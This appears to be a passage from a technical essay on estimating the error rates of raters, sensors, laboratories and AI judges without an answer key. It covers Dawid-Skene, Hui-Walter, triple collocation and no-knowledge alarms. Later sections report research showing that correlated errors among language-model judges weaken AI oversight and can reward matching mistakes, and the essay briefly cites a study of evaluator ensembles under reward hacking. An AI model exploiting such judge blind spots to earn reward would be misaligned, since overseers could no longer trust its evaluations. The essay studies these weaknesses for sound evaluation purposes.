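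A second solution exists because the square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8. If the raters were right only 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time, the first two would still agree on 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 74 percent of items, and the other two pairs would also agree as often as before. This mirror solution swaps "correct" and "incorrect" throughout, and collecting more labels cannot rule it out. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) excludes it by assuming that every worker errs less than half the time. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) first calculates the size of each worker's margin and then determines its sign.

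The method needs many more items when the raters' accuracy is close to chance. For three raters who are each 90 percent accurate, it takes about 320 shared items to get a standard error of 2 percentage points on each rater's estimated accuracy, compared with 225 items with an answer key. If the raters are each 60 percent accurate, the same precision takes more than 11,000 items without a key, compared with 600 with one. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), which applies the three-way formula to sources of machine-learning labels, proves an upper limit on the estimation error, and this limit rises steeply as the weakest source's accuracy approaches chance.

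Real projects have more than three workers, and few workers label everything. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) handles this by sorting a worker's colleagues into pairs, applying the three-worker method to that worker and each pair, and combining the estimates.

### Raters whose errors lean one way

A single accuracy figure doesn't show the direction of a rater's errors. If half of all prompts are harmful, a rater who flags every harmful prompt and 40 percent of the harmless ones is 80 percent accurate. A rater with the opposite bias, who misses 40 percent of the harmful prompts and flags no harmless ones, is also 80 percent accurate.

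Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a model that separates such cases. They were concerned with errors in patient records, where the true response is often unavailable. In their model, each observer has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each label for each true category. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, write the probability that $M$ raters give an item the labels $k_1, \dots, k_M$ as

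$$P(k_1, \dots, k_M) = \sum_{k} P(\text{truth} = k) \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(\text{rater } m \text{ says } k_m \mid \text{truth} = k)$$

The product expresses the model's main assumption, that the raters' labels are independent once the true category is fixed.

If the confusion matrices were known, anyone could calculate the probability of each true label. If the true labels were known, anyone could count up the confusion matrices. The algorithm starts from a rough guess, such as the share of votes for each label, and alternates between two steps:

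1. Using the current confusion matrices and category frequencies, calculate the probability that each item belongs to each category.
2. Using those probabilities as fractional counts, recalculate the matrices and frequencies.

Suppose 30 percent of prompts are harmful. Two strict raters each flag 95 percent of harmful prompts and 50 percent of harmless ones, while a more careful rater flags 90 percent of harmful prompts and 5 percent of harmless ones. The strict raters flag a prompt and the careful one does not. If the prompt is harmful, this pattern has a weight of 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.027. If it is harmless, the weight is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.166. The probability that the prompt is harmful is 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.166), or about 14 percent, although two of the three raters flagged it. In the second step, the prompt counts as 0.14 of a harmful item and 0.86 of a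 harmless one, which adds to the strict raters' estimated rate of false alarms. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

### When is the solution unique?

To estimate error rates from agreement, the raters' answers must supply at least as many independent proportions as there are unknowns. Three raters who answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers, and since the proportions of those patterns must add up to 1, seven are free to vary. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* points out that this matches the number of unknowns, namely two error rates for each of three tests plus the share of subjects who have the disease. Two raters supply only three free proportions for five unknowns.

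Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a solution. If one of the three raters answers at random, there are still seven equations and seven unknowns, but her labels carry no information about the truth. That leaves the two-rater problem, which can't be solved.

Three-way patterns are hard to measure when there are many categories. Three raters choosing among ten categories can produce 1,000 combinations, and most will be rare. Ibrahim and colleagues instead use the 100 combinations that each pair of raters can produce. These take fewer labels to estimate, but the method needs stronger assumptions about the raters. Ibrahim and Fu (2021) explain in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that one version of this earlier method requires two separate groups of raters, each with a "class specialist" for every category. A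 specialist in wolves rarely calls another animal a wolf. Their 2021 method needs only one set of specialists among all the raters, if the missing pair counts can be filled in accurately.

The other raters must label some of the same items as the specialists, though nobody has to know who the specialists are. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest assigning work so that every pair of raters shares some items. A developer who gives each item to whichever three workers are free may save money but end up with labels that can't be used to estimate error rates.

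Even under these conditions, the solution is unique only up to a renaming of the categories, so ten categories give more than 3.6 million equivalent solutions. Assuming that most raters are usually right determines which names are correct, just as it rules out the mirror solution for two categories. The alternating algorithm can also stop at estimates that aren't the best available. Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure", but Ibrahim and colleagues note that the quality of its answer is hard to characterize in general.

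Researchers now apply the model to AI judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses it to estimate how uncertain a panel's verdict is on each item, and chooses whichever of the two mirror solutions agrees more with the majority vote. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reviews extensions that add the difficulty of each item, the quality of each judge, or correlations between judges. These make the model more realistic but add unknowns. Ibrahim and Fu warn that for several models with item difficulty and annotator ability, it is unclear whether the data can determine the unknowns.

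### Two tests in two populations

A developer with two instruments instead of three can still estimate their error rates by using both on two groups of items. Hui and Walter (1980) developed this method for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. It assumes that the disease is more common in one population than in the other, that each test has the same error rates in both, and that the two tests' errors are independent given a person's true condition.

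Write $\theta_g$ for the share of population $g$ that has the disease, $\alpha_h$ for the false positive rate of test $h$ and $\beta_h$ for its false negative rate. The probability that both tests are positive is

$$\theta_g(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2) + (1-\theta_g)\,\alpha_1\alpha_2$$

The other three outcomes have similar formulas. Each population supplies three free proportions, so two populations supply six. There are also six unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences. If the prevalences were equal, the second population would only repeat the information in the first.

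Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Their data covered 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 at a Missouri sanatorium. An earlier study had given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, which provided an independent check on the estimated false negative rates.

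| Quantity | Estimated from agreement | Measured in culture-confirmed patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mantoux false negatives | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Tine false negatives | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Mantoux false positives | 0.7% | |
| Tine false positives | 1.6% | |
| Prevalence in the school district | 2.7% | |
| Prevalence in the sanatorium | 71.7% | |

The match is encouraging, particularly because one might expect two skin tests to fail on the same people. But it covers only the false negatives, and the confirmed patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data. The example was also easy. One group had so few infected people, and the other so many, that Hui and Walter got nearly the same error rates for the Tine test by treating the Mantoux test as perfect.

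These data also have a mirror solution, in which the prevalences are 97.3 and 28.3 percent and the tests are nearly always wrong. It fits equally well, but we can rule it out because we already know that the standard test is better than chance.

The method can require very large samples. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, calculates that 50,000 samples would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 70 percent to within about 5 percentage points. About 320 animals known to be infected would give the same precision.

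The same design could work for two automatic checkers that grade answers from a weak model and a strong one, since the strong model will give more right answers. But the checkers' error rates probably won't be the same for both models, as the design assumes. One study in the previous section found that AI judges catch fewer of the wrong answers that stronger models write. Having one model answer an easier and a harder set of questions might come closer to meeting the assumption, but mistakes on harder questions can also be harder to catch.

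### Three sensors and an unknown temperature

For instruments that give numbers instead of categories, covariances play the role of agreement rates. The covariance of two sensors measures how far their readings rise and fall together. McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues (2014), in *Extended triple collocation*, set out a method that oceanographers and hydrologists use to compare satellites, local instruments and computer models. Sensor $i$ gives the reading

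$$X_i = \alpha_i + \beta_i t + \varepsilon_i$$

where $t$ is the true value, $\alpha_i$ is a constant offset, $\beta_i$ is the sensor's sensitivity and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. The method assumes that the random errors are unrelated to the true value and to one another. The covariance of two different sensors then contains only the signal they share:

$$C_{ij} = \beta_i\beta_j\sigma_t^2 \qquad (i \neq j)$$

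A sensor's covariance with itself, which is its variance, also includes its own error:

$$C_{ii} = \beta_i^2\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_{\varepsilon_i}^2$$

Combining the three pairs as before isolates the signal in the first sensor, $C_{12}C_{13}/C_{23} = \beta_1^2\sigma_t^2$. Subtracting it from the sensor's total variance leaves the variance of its random error:

$$\sigma_{\varepsilon_1}^2 = C_{11} - \frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}}$$

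Suppose three thermometers have $C_{12} = 20$, $C_{13} = 12.8$ and $C_{23} = 16$. The first thermometer's signal variance is 20 × 12.8 / 16 = 16. If its readings have a total variance of 17, its random error has a variance of 1, or a standard deviation of 1 degree.

The covariances also give the thermometers' relative sensitivities. If the first thermometer is the reference, with $\beta_1 = 1$, then $\beta_2 = C_{23}/C_{13} = 1.25$ and $\beta_3 = C_{23}/C_{12} = 0.8$. So if $\beta_1$ really is 1, a 10-degree rise in the true temperature raises the second thermometer's reading by 12.5 degrees and the third's by 8. The data can't confirm that $\beta_1$ is 1, because there are seven unknowns but only six variances and covariances. Doubling every sensitivity and halving the standard deviation of the true temperature would leave all six unchanged.

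Offsets don't appear in the covariances, since adding 2 degrees to every reading doesn't change how readings vary. Comparing the sensors' averages reveals the differences between their offsets, and Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues (2012) state in *Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization* that one data set has to supply the zero point for the others. If the sensor that produced that data set reads 2 degrees high, calibrating the others against it makes them read 2 degrees high as well.

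McColl and colleagues applied the method to ocean wind data from buoys, satellites and a weather forecasting model. Using more than 32,000 matched readings from one satellite product, they estimated that its east-west winds had a random error of 1.05 meters per second and a correlation of 0.985 with the unknown true wind. They repeated the analysis with two other satellite products. The buoys hadn't changed, so their estimated error should have stayed the same, but it varied slightly more than chance would explain. McColl and colleagues attribute this to subtle violations of the assumptions or to inaccurate corrections for the different areas that a buoy and a satellite measure.

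Such repetition is useful because the assumptions can't be checked with a single set of three sensors. Danielson, Johannessen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* that the method has exactly as many equations as unknowns. Any correlation between errors must therefore be known in advance or small enough to ignore.

Good estimates of random error can be useful even when the absolute bias is unknown, because they show how much weight to give each source. In *Assimilation of the SCATSAR-SWI with SURFEX*, Vural, Schneider and colleagues (2020) estimated the error of satellite soil-moisture readings at each point in Austria by comparing them with a different type of satellite sensor and a land-surface model. They then used these estimates to weight the readings in a forecasting system. Forecasts of temperature and humidity improved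 slightly or not at all. Where the estimated satellite error was small, the system's soil-moisture values became less accurate when compared with rainfall minus evaporation. The method may have underestimated some of those errors, though rainfall minus evaporation is only a rough guide to soil moisture.

### Which sensor is biased?

If two thermometers agree on average and a third reads 2 degrees higher, the third may read 2 degrees too high, or it may be correct and the other two may read 2 degrees too low. The data fit both explanations equally well. Corrada-Emmanuel, Zahrebelski and Pantridge (2019) show in *Error Correcting Algorithms for Sparsely Correlated Regressors* that subtracting one sensor's readings from another's removes the true value and leaves only the difference between their errors. Any constant added to all the biases therefore cancels out.

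One proposal is to choose the explanation with the smallest total bias, which here means treating the single odd sensor as biased. This is reasonable when faults are rare and unrelated, such as a damaged camera on a self-driving car. With five sensors, the rule can correctly identify two that share the same bias, but if three share it, the rule wrongly identifies the two good ones as biased.

Comparing devices with one another cannot reveal an error they all share. The five pulse oximeters described earlier read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on dark skin than on light skin. Comparing their readings could show that this gap differs by up to 0.9 points between devices, but detecting the 0.6 points common to all five required arterial blood samples.

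### Laboratories and harsh raters

In 1959 W. J. Youden of the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) published a simple graphical way to separate a laboratory's bias from its random error. Each laboratory measures two samples and is plotted as one point, with its first result on the horizontal axis and its second on the vertical axis. NIST's *Youden PT Analysis Supplement for OWM PT Reports* (2023) describes how to read the graph using a 45-degree line through the average or median result. A laboratory that reads too high by the same amount on both samples lies on the line, and random error moves it away from the line.

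If a laboratory's results differ from the group's median by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the distances along and away from the diagonal are

$$\text{systematic part} = \frac{|d_1 + d_2|}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{random part} = \frac{|d_1 - d_2|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A laboratory that is 3 units high on one sample and 5 on the other has a systematic part of 5.7 and a random part of 1.4. This one point is weak evidence of bias, since a laboratory with no bias will be high on both samples a quarter of the time by chance. The pattern of all the points is more informative. They form a round cloud if random error dominates, but the cloud stretches along the diagonal if laboratories have different biases.

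MedCalc's *Youden plot* notes that Youden's original version requires two similar samples with values reasonably close together. Otherwise, a laboratory whose bias depends on the size of the measurement would appear to have random error. The center of the graph is only the group's typical result, so an error common to every laboratory moves the center without moving any laboratory away from it. NIST also cautions that a laboratory that submits several results pulls the center toward itself.

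Models of rater severity apply similar reasoning to scores. In the simplest version, the score that rater $j$ gives to answer $i$ is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \text{quality}_i - \text{severity}_j + \text{noise}_{ij}$$

When two raters score the same answers, the quality of the answers is the same for both, so the average difference between their scores estimates the difference in their severity. Raters who share no answers can still be compared through other raters. If Ana scores 0.5 points below Ben on the answers they share, and Ben scores 0.3 below Carla, then Ana is about 0.8 points harsher than Carla. But if two groups of raters have no answers in common, directly or through others, a low average in one group could mean harsh raters or poor answers. John Linacre's many-facet Rasch model, published in 1989 and common in educational testing, applies the same idea to graded scales by including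 the rater's severity among the factors that determine the odds of each score.

Adding one point to every rater's severity and one point to every answer's quality changes no predicted score. Analysts therefore usually set the average severity to zero by convention, which does not show that the average rater is fair. A single severity value per rater also cannot represent a rater who is harsh only toward some kinds of answer. If every rater is too generous to confident-sounding answers, the model overestimates the quality of those answers.

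A severity model could adjust for differences in average score among the three psychiatrists described earlier, but not for their disagreements about which replies were better. Severity cancels out when raters only choose the better of two answers, but raters can still differ in reliability. For AI judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* cites variants of the Bradley-Terry model that include a parameter for each judge's quality or sensitivity to differences, so that an erratic judge influences the scores less.

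### An alarm that needs only counts

All these estimates depend on assumptions about how errors arise. In two short papers, Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel asks what can be proved about AI judges without such assumptions. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an alarm that goes off only if no possible answer key would let every judge meet a required accuracy. This holds however the judges' errors are correlated.

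*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies the idea to 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers for testing AI judges. The two judges are GPT-4 and the combined vote of the benchmark's creators.

| Verdict | Creators | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer better | 5 | 4 |
| Second answer better | 10 | 18 |
| Tie | 10 | 3 |

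Suppose a developer requires both judges to be right on more than two-thirds of the comparisons in each category. GPT-4 preferred the first answer only four times, so it can meet the requirement only if the first answer is truly better in at most five comparisons. It declared three ties, so there can be at most four true ties. The creators preferred the second answer ten times, so the second answer can be truly better in at most 14 comparisons. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 comparisons, so at least one judge fails the requirement whatever the right answers are.

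A computer checks every possible set of totals for the answer key, and here there are 351. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would go off for any required accuracy above 46 percent, but the counts he gives don't support that figure. If the first answer were truly better in 6 comparisons, the second better in 15, and the two tied in 4, GPT-4 could be right on 4, 15 and 3 of them respectively, and the creators on 5, 10 and 4. Both judges would then be at least two-thirds right in every category, even when their verdicts are matched item by item. The alarm is therefore valid only for requirements above two-thirds.

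The correction makes the alarm less sensitive but doesn't change its logic. Corrada-Emmanuel compared GPT-4's verdicts with the majority view of human experts and found that GPT-4 had recognized only about 14 percent of the ties. An alarm set at 50 percent would not have gone off. Counts give only an upper limit on the judges' accuracy, and their true accuracy may be far lower.

Comparing two judges' verdicts item by item can catch more failures than comparing their totals. Suppose each judge prefers the first answer in 10 comparisons and declares a tie in the other 10. Their totals are identical, but they may still have disagreed on every item. In that case, at most one judge was right each time, so at least one of them was wrong on at least 10 of the 20 items.

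The same reasoning applies to people. The human experts who judged MT-Bench agreed with one another about 80 percent of the time. If two experts disagree on 20 percent of comparisons, at least one is wrong in each of those cases, so their average accuracy can't exceed 90 percent. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that researchers who build answer keys from disagreeing experts should report such limits.

When the alarm goes off, it doesn't show which judge is faulty, because different judges can be wrong under different answer keys. Using the alarm also means assuming that a correct answer exists. For a question of taste, it may only show that no single answer key can satisfy everyone.

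If the judges agree on every item, the alarm does not go off, whatever the required accuracy, because their verdicts could all be correct. The three-rater formula is more misleading here because it calculates that each rater is 100 percent accurate, even if they all made the same mistakes.

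## Which errors does agreement fail to reveal?

Agreement between instruments is good evidence of accuracy only if they tend to fail on different items. When the same cause leads all of them to the same mistake, the formulas in the previous section count that mistake as a correct answer.

### Three raters fooled by the same items

Suppose 20 percent of items are misleading enough to fool all three raters. On the other 80 percent, the raters err independently and are 90, 80 and 70 percent accurate. Raters 1 and 2 agree on every misleading item and on 74 percent of the ordinary ones, so their overall agreement is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.792. The other two pairs agree on 0.728 and 0.696 of items. The three-rater formula then gives

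$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.584 \times 0.456}{0.392} \approx 0.679$$

which makes rater 1 about 91 percent accurate.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary items | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy estimated from agreement | 91% | 85% | 78% |
| True accuracy on all items | 72% | 64% | 56% |

The estimated accuracies are even higher than the raters' actual accuracy on ordinary items, because agreeing on misleading items makes all the raters look more reliable. The estimates imply that 99.5 percent of unanimous verdicts are right, but only 66 percent are.

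More labels would not help distinguish these three raters from three independent raters with the estimated accuracies. If both categories are equally common and errors are equally likely in each, the two groups would produce every pattern of labels with exactly the same frequency.

### Nine judges worth two

A panel's "effective votes" measure how much its members' shared errors reduce the value of having several of them. If $k$ judges' errors all have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the average of their errors has variance $\sigma^2(1 + (k-1)\rho)/k$. That equals the variance for a smaller number of independent judges:

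$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven model families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common choice as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

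The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best single judge. In a simulation, the majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates at each level of difficulty was right about 94 percent of the time. The real judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them.

Effective votes describe an average over pairs of judges, so they don't determine how often the whole panel fails. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half of the items and no two judges' errors are correlated. All three could be wrong together on anywhere from none to a quarter of the items. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 language models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted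 2.3 percent. Nine problems with faulty answer keys would be enough to explain the difference.

### Could the answer key be wrong?

All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences according to Kohli's answer key, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if the judges were independent. Some of these may be errors in the key. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people chose the label that Kohli treated as correct. Across all 51, an average of 35 percent of people chose the panel's answer. But five of the 51 were among the third of pairs on which people disagreed least, and the key is probably right about most of those.

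So perhaps 22 of the 51 pairs are open to serious dispute, although someone would have to re-examine them to find out how many are errors in the key. Some of the other 29 might be errors too, since a majority of people can be wrong. But errors in the key can't explain most of the correlation. Assuming the judges are equally accurate, even if they were right on all 51 pairs, the average correlation would fall only to about 0.33, and the panel would be worth about 2.5 votes. Kohli found a similar value, 2.67, on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

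Faulty keys matter much more on some other tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that on eight benchmarks, at least three-quarters of the models' apparent errors came from wrong labels or bad questions. A key that many models contradict is therefore worth checking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, describes a review of every exam question that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong keys in one exam, while other questions were hard or depended on images.

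### Do errors grow more alike as models improve?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection, of 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and other similarities.

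Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compared models of similar ability from different developers and subtracted the agreement that two models' accuracies would produce by chance. Similarity was only slightly greater on the hardest questions, so even if stronger models fail only on those, that explains little of the trend.

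Faulty answer keys could explain more of the agreement between models on answers marked wrong. Suppose 3 percent of the keys in a four-option test are wrong, and the models' real errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options. When the key marks two models wrong, they gave the same answer about 36 percent of the time if each is 60 percent accurate, and about 73 percent of the time if each is 90 percent accurate. Two strong models rarely make real errors on the same question, so when the key marks both wrong, usually the key is faulty and both gave the correct answer.

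Models do share real errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*) found an average correlation of 0.28 between models' errors on a set of simple statements with almost no labeling mistakes. It is less certain that real errors become more alike as models improve. The two studies that found this trend used models from early 2025 or before.

When AI judges share errors with the models they grade, those errors can earn reward. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Goel and colleagues found that judges grading free-form answers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy.

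### Where agreement works, and where it doesn't

Agreement between models can still be very informative when there are many ways to be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had four models from different developers solve problems separately, then used their agreement to choose among 12 solutions from one of the models. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this method selected a correct solution 56.7 percent of the time, the highest rate possible with those solutions. Choosing the most common answer among the 12 was correct 36.7 percent of the time. All four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the competition problems and on 0.4 percent of the problems in an easier set.

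They did so more often on science questions (3.0 percent) and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question (14.3 percent). The MMLU-Pro figure may be too high. The panel's consensus was right only 46 percent of the time, but Chen measured 85 percent accuracy for one of its members on questions from the same test. Many of the apparent errors may therefore have come from how Liu posed or graded the questions.

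Many models can choose the same plausible wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote of 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

Averaging numerical estimates has the same limit. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small and medium-sized models to estimate quantities that can range over many orders of magnitude. Combining 30 answers from the same model typically reduced the error by only 1.7 percent. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the error would have fallen by at least 74 percent. Combining different models did not remove their average bias either, because nearly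 all of them tended to overestimate. An audit suggested that wrong answer keys were not the main cause.

When copies of a model debated their estimates for three rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93 percent. This made the estimates look more reliable, but they were not much more accurate because the error they shared was almost unchanged.

Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues explain why with a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim. If the judges wrongly accept fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is

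$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In one study, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between the judges' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The judges were simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. If each judge accepts 20 percent of false claims, that drop in correlation reduces the share that both accept only from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. The measured share fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Making each judge more accurate reduced shared errors more than using different model families did.

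Some biases are common among AI judges but weaker in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares AI and human ratings of how wordy models' answers were. The AI ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the answers' length, and the human ratings had a correlation of 0.44. Human raters who don't share a bias can therefore expose it, whereas more AI judges would only repeat it.

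### Models that allow raters to share errors

Statisticians have extended the Dawid-Skene model to raters whose errors are related, but every relationship adds unknowns. Three yes-or-no raters can give eight patterns of answers, which provide seven free proportions, and the model already has seven unknowns when errors are independent. Letting one pair's errors be related adds two more, one for each true category. A fourth rater raises the number of free proportions to 15, which leaves room for some relationships but not for a separate one between every pair.

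Suppose raters A and B agree on 78 percent of items and every other pair among four raters agrees on 68 percent. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A and B | 80% | 87% |
| Accuracy of C and D | 80% | 74% |
| Pair that shares extra errors | A and B | C and D |

Suppose raters A and B agree more often than raters C and D, who agree on 68 percent of items. One explanation is that all four raters are 80 percent accurate. Independent raters with that accuracy would agree on 68 percent of items, so A and B's extra agreement comes from shared mistakes. Another explanation is that A and B agree more because they are more accurate, while shared mistakes raise C and D's agreement to 68 percent. If errors fall equally on two equally common categories, both explanations predict the same frequency for every pattern of labels. An analyst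 would need outside information to choose between them, such as knowing that A and B consult the same AI model.

Ariel Jaffe and colleagues developed a more general version in *Unsupervised ensemble learning with dependent classifiers* (2016). Their model sorts classifiers into groups. Members of a group may share a hidden influence, but different groups must err independently given the true label. The data can help determine the groups, but the model fails if one influence affects every group. Other methods estimate answer quality separately from a hidden factor that affects every judge, such as a preference for long answers. These methods need an assumption about how the two differ, or they could confuse one with the other.

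Kohli tested whether better ways of combining votes could recover the accuracy lost to the nine judges' shared errors. The Dawid-Skene method scored 70.7 percent on the main dataset, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. Weighting judges by their accuracy, which requires knowing some correct answers, raised the result to only 72.2 percent.

If all the judges make the same error, no method can detect it from their verdicts alone, as Gorbett and colleagues prove. Their proof uses a case in which every judge accepts a statement and rejects its opposite. If the statement is true, all the judges are right, and if its opposite is true, they are all wrong. The verdicts are the same either way, so only an assumption or outside evidence about the truth can distinguish the two cases.

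An offset shared by all the judges cancels out when their scores are compared with each other, as it does with thermometers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) extends this to shared errors that vary from answer to answer, the kind that can mislead training. *Wrong Together* (2026) estimates how large shared errors can be in practice, using language models that simulate how people in different countries would answer questions. About 58 percent of the variance in the models' errors was common to all of them. Roughly two-thirds of that common part was the same for every country, so it canceled when the researchers compared countries. The rest stayed in those comparisons, and disagreement between the models could not reveal it.

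### Preferences or biases?

When a question has a factual answer, outside evidence can in principle show that everyone is wrong. Errors about a person's own preferences are harder to detect. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behavior alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

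They describe a person with two components. A reward function $R$ represents what she wants, and a planner $p$ represents how she turns wants into actions, including any biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, $p(R)$. Suppose a rater always picks the more confident-sounding answer. At least four explanations fit:

- She wants correct answers but mistakes confidence for correctness.
- She wants confident-sounding answers and chooses them perfectly.
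- She wants hesitant-sounding answers and always does the opposite of what would satisfy her.
- She wants nothing in particular and picks confident answers by reflex.

The same construction works for any behavior, so observing her in every possible situation would not show which explanation is correct. The difference matters to a developer, who should correct for her preference for confidence under the first explanation but satisfy it under the second.

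Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest one, and Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether that would work here. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the true explanation is a particular planner and reward. A program containing both can compute the person's behavior by running the planner on the reward. A few extra lines can then define a new reward that pays her for doing exactly that, along with a perfectly rational planner. Hence

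$$\text{complexity(perfectly rational explanation)} \le \text{complexity(true explanation)} + \text{constant}$$

The constant covers the extra lines and doesn't depend on the person. Similar arguments apply to the reflex and to the person who always acts against her own wishes. These explanations may even be simpler than the true one, which has to distinguish her wants from her biases. The theorem means that we can't rely on simplicity to find the right explanation, though it doesn't prove that the simplest explanation is always wrong, since the constant could matter in a particular case.

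People often infer each other's wishes correctly, and the usual explanation is that they make assumptions about how others think. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions are necessary, but argue that observation alone cannot supply them. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman had already built some of these assumptions into a model, which allows for false beliefs and for giving in to immediate temptation. It can infer that someone who set out for a vegetarian café but stopped at a doughnut shop on the way would have preferred, on reflection, to reach the café. That inference is correct if the person gave in to temptation, but if he simply changed his mind, the model would treat a preference as a bias.

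Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). One version of their algorithm was given the goals of simulated people on some tasks, learned from their behavior how they planned, and used this to infer their goals on other tasks. Another version relied on the assumption that they were close to rational. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that imitated human planning was so inaccurate that its errors usually canceled the benefit.

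Tasks with known goals play the same role as measurement standards in calibration. If a rater is trying to pick correct answers, questions with verified answers can reveal her bias toward confidence. Applying that estimate to other questions requires assuming that her goal and bias stay the same. Asking her what she wants also helps, but only if her answer is reasonably accurate.

### When careful laboratories agreed

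Physicists have agreed on wrong values despite strong incentives to find systematic errors. In 1941 Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light and recommended a value of 299,776 kilometers per second, with an uncertainty of 4. He thought the value had finally settled. Within a decade, new methods using microwaves and modulated light gave results about 16 kilometers per second higher. The present value is 299,792.458, so Birge's was too low by about four times its stated uncertainty.

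Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined this case and other physical constants in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986). They compared past measurements and recommended values with later, more accurate ones, and found that scientists had consistently underestimated their errors. Since repeated readings don't reveal a systematic error, scientists must use judgment to estimate its likely size. Henrion and Fischhoff compared this underestimation to the overconfidence psychologists find when people estimate uncertain quantities.

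Laboratories can also influence one another. A physicist may keep looking for mistakes while a result differs from the accepted value, then stop once it matches. Even if each correction is legitimate, the published results would agree more closely than independent measurements should.

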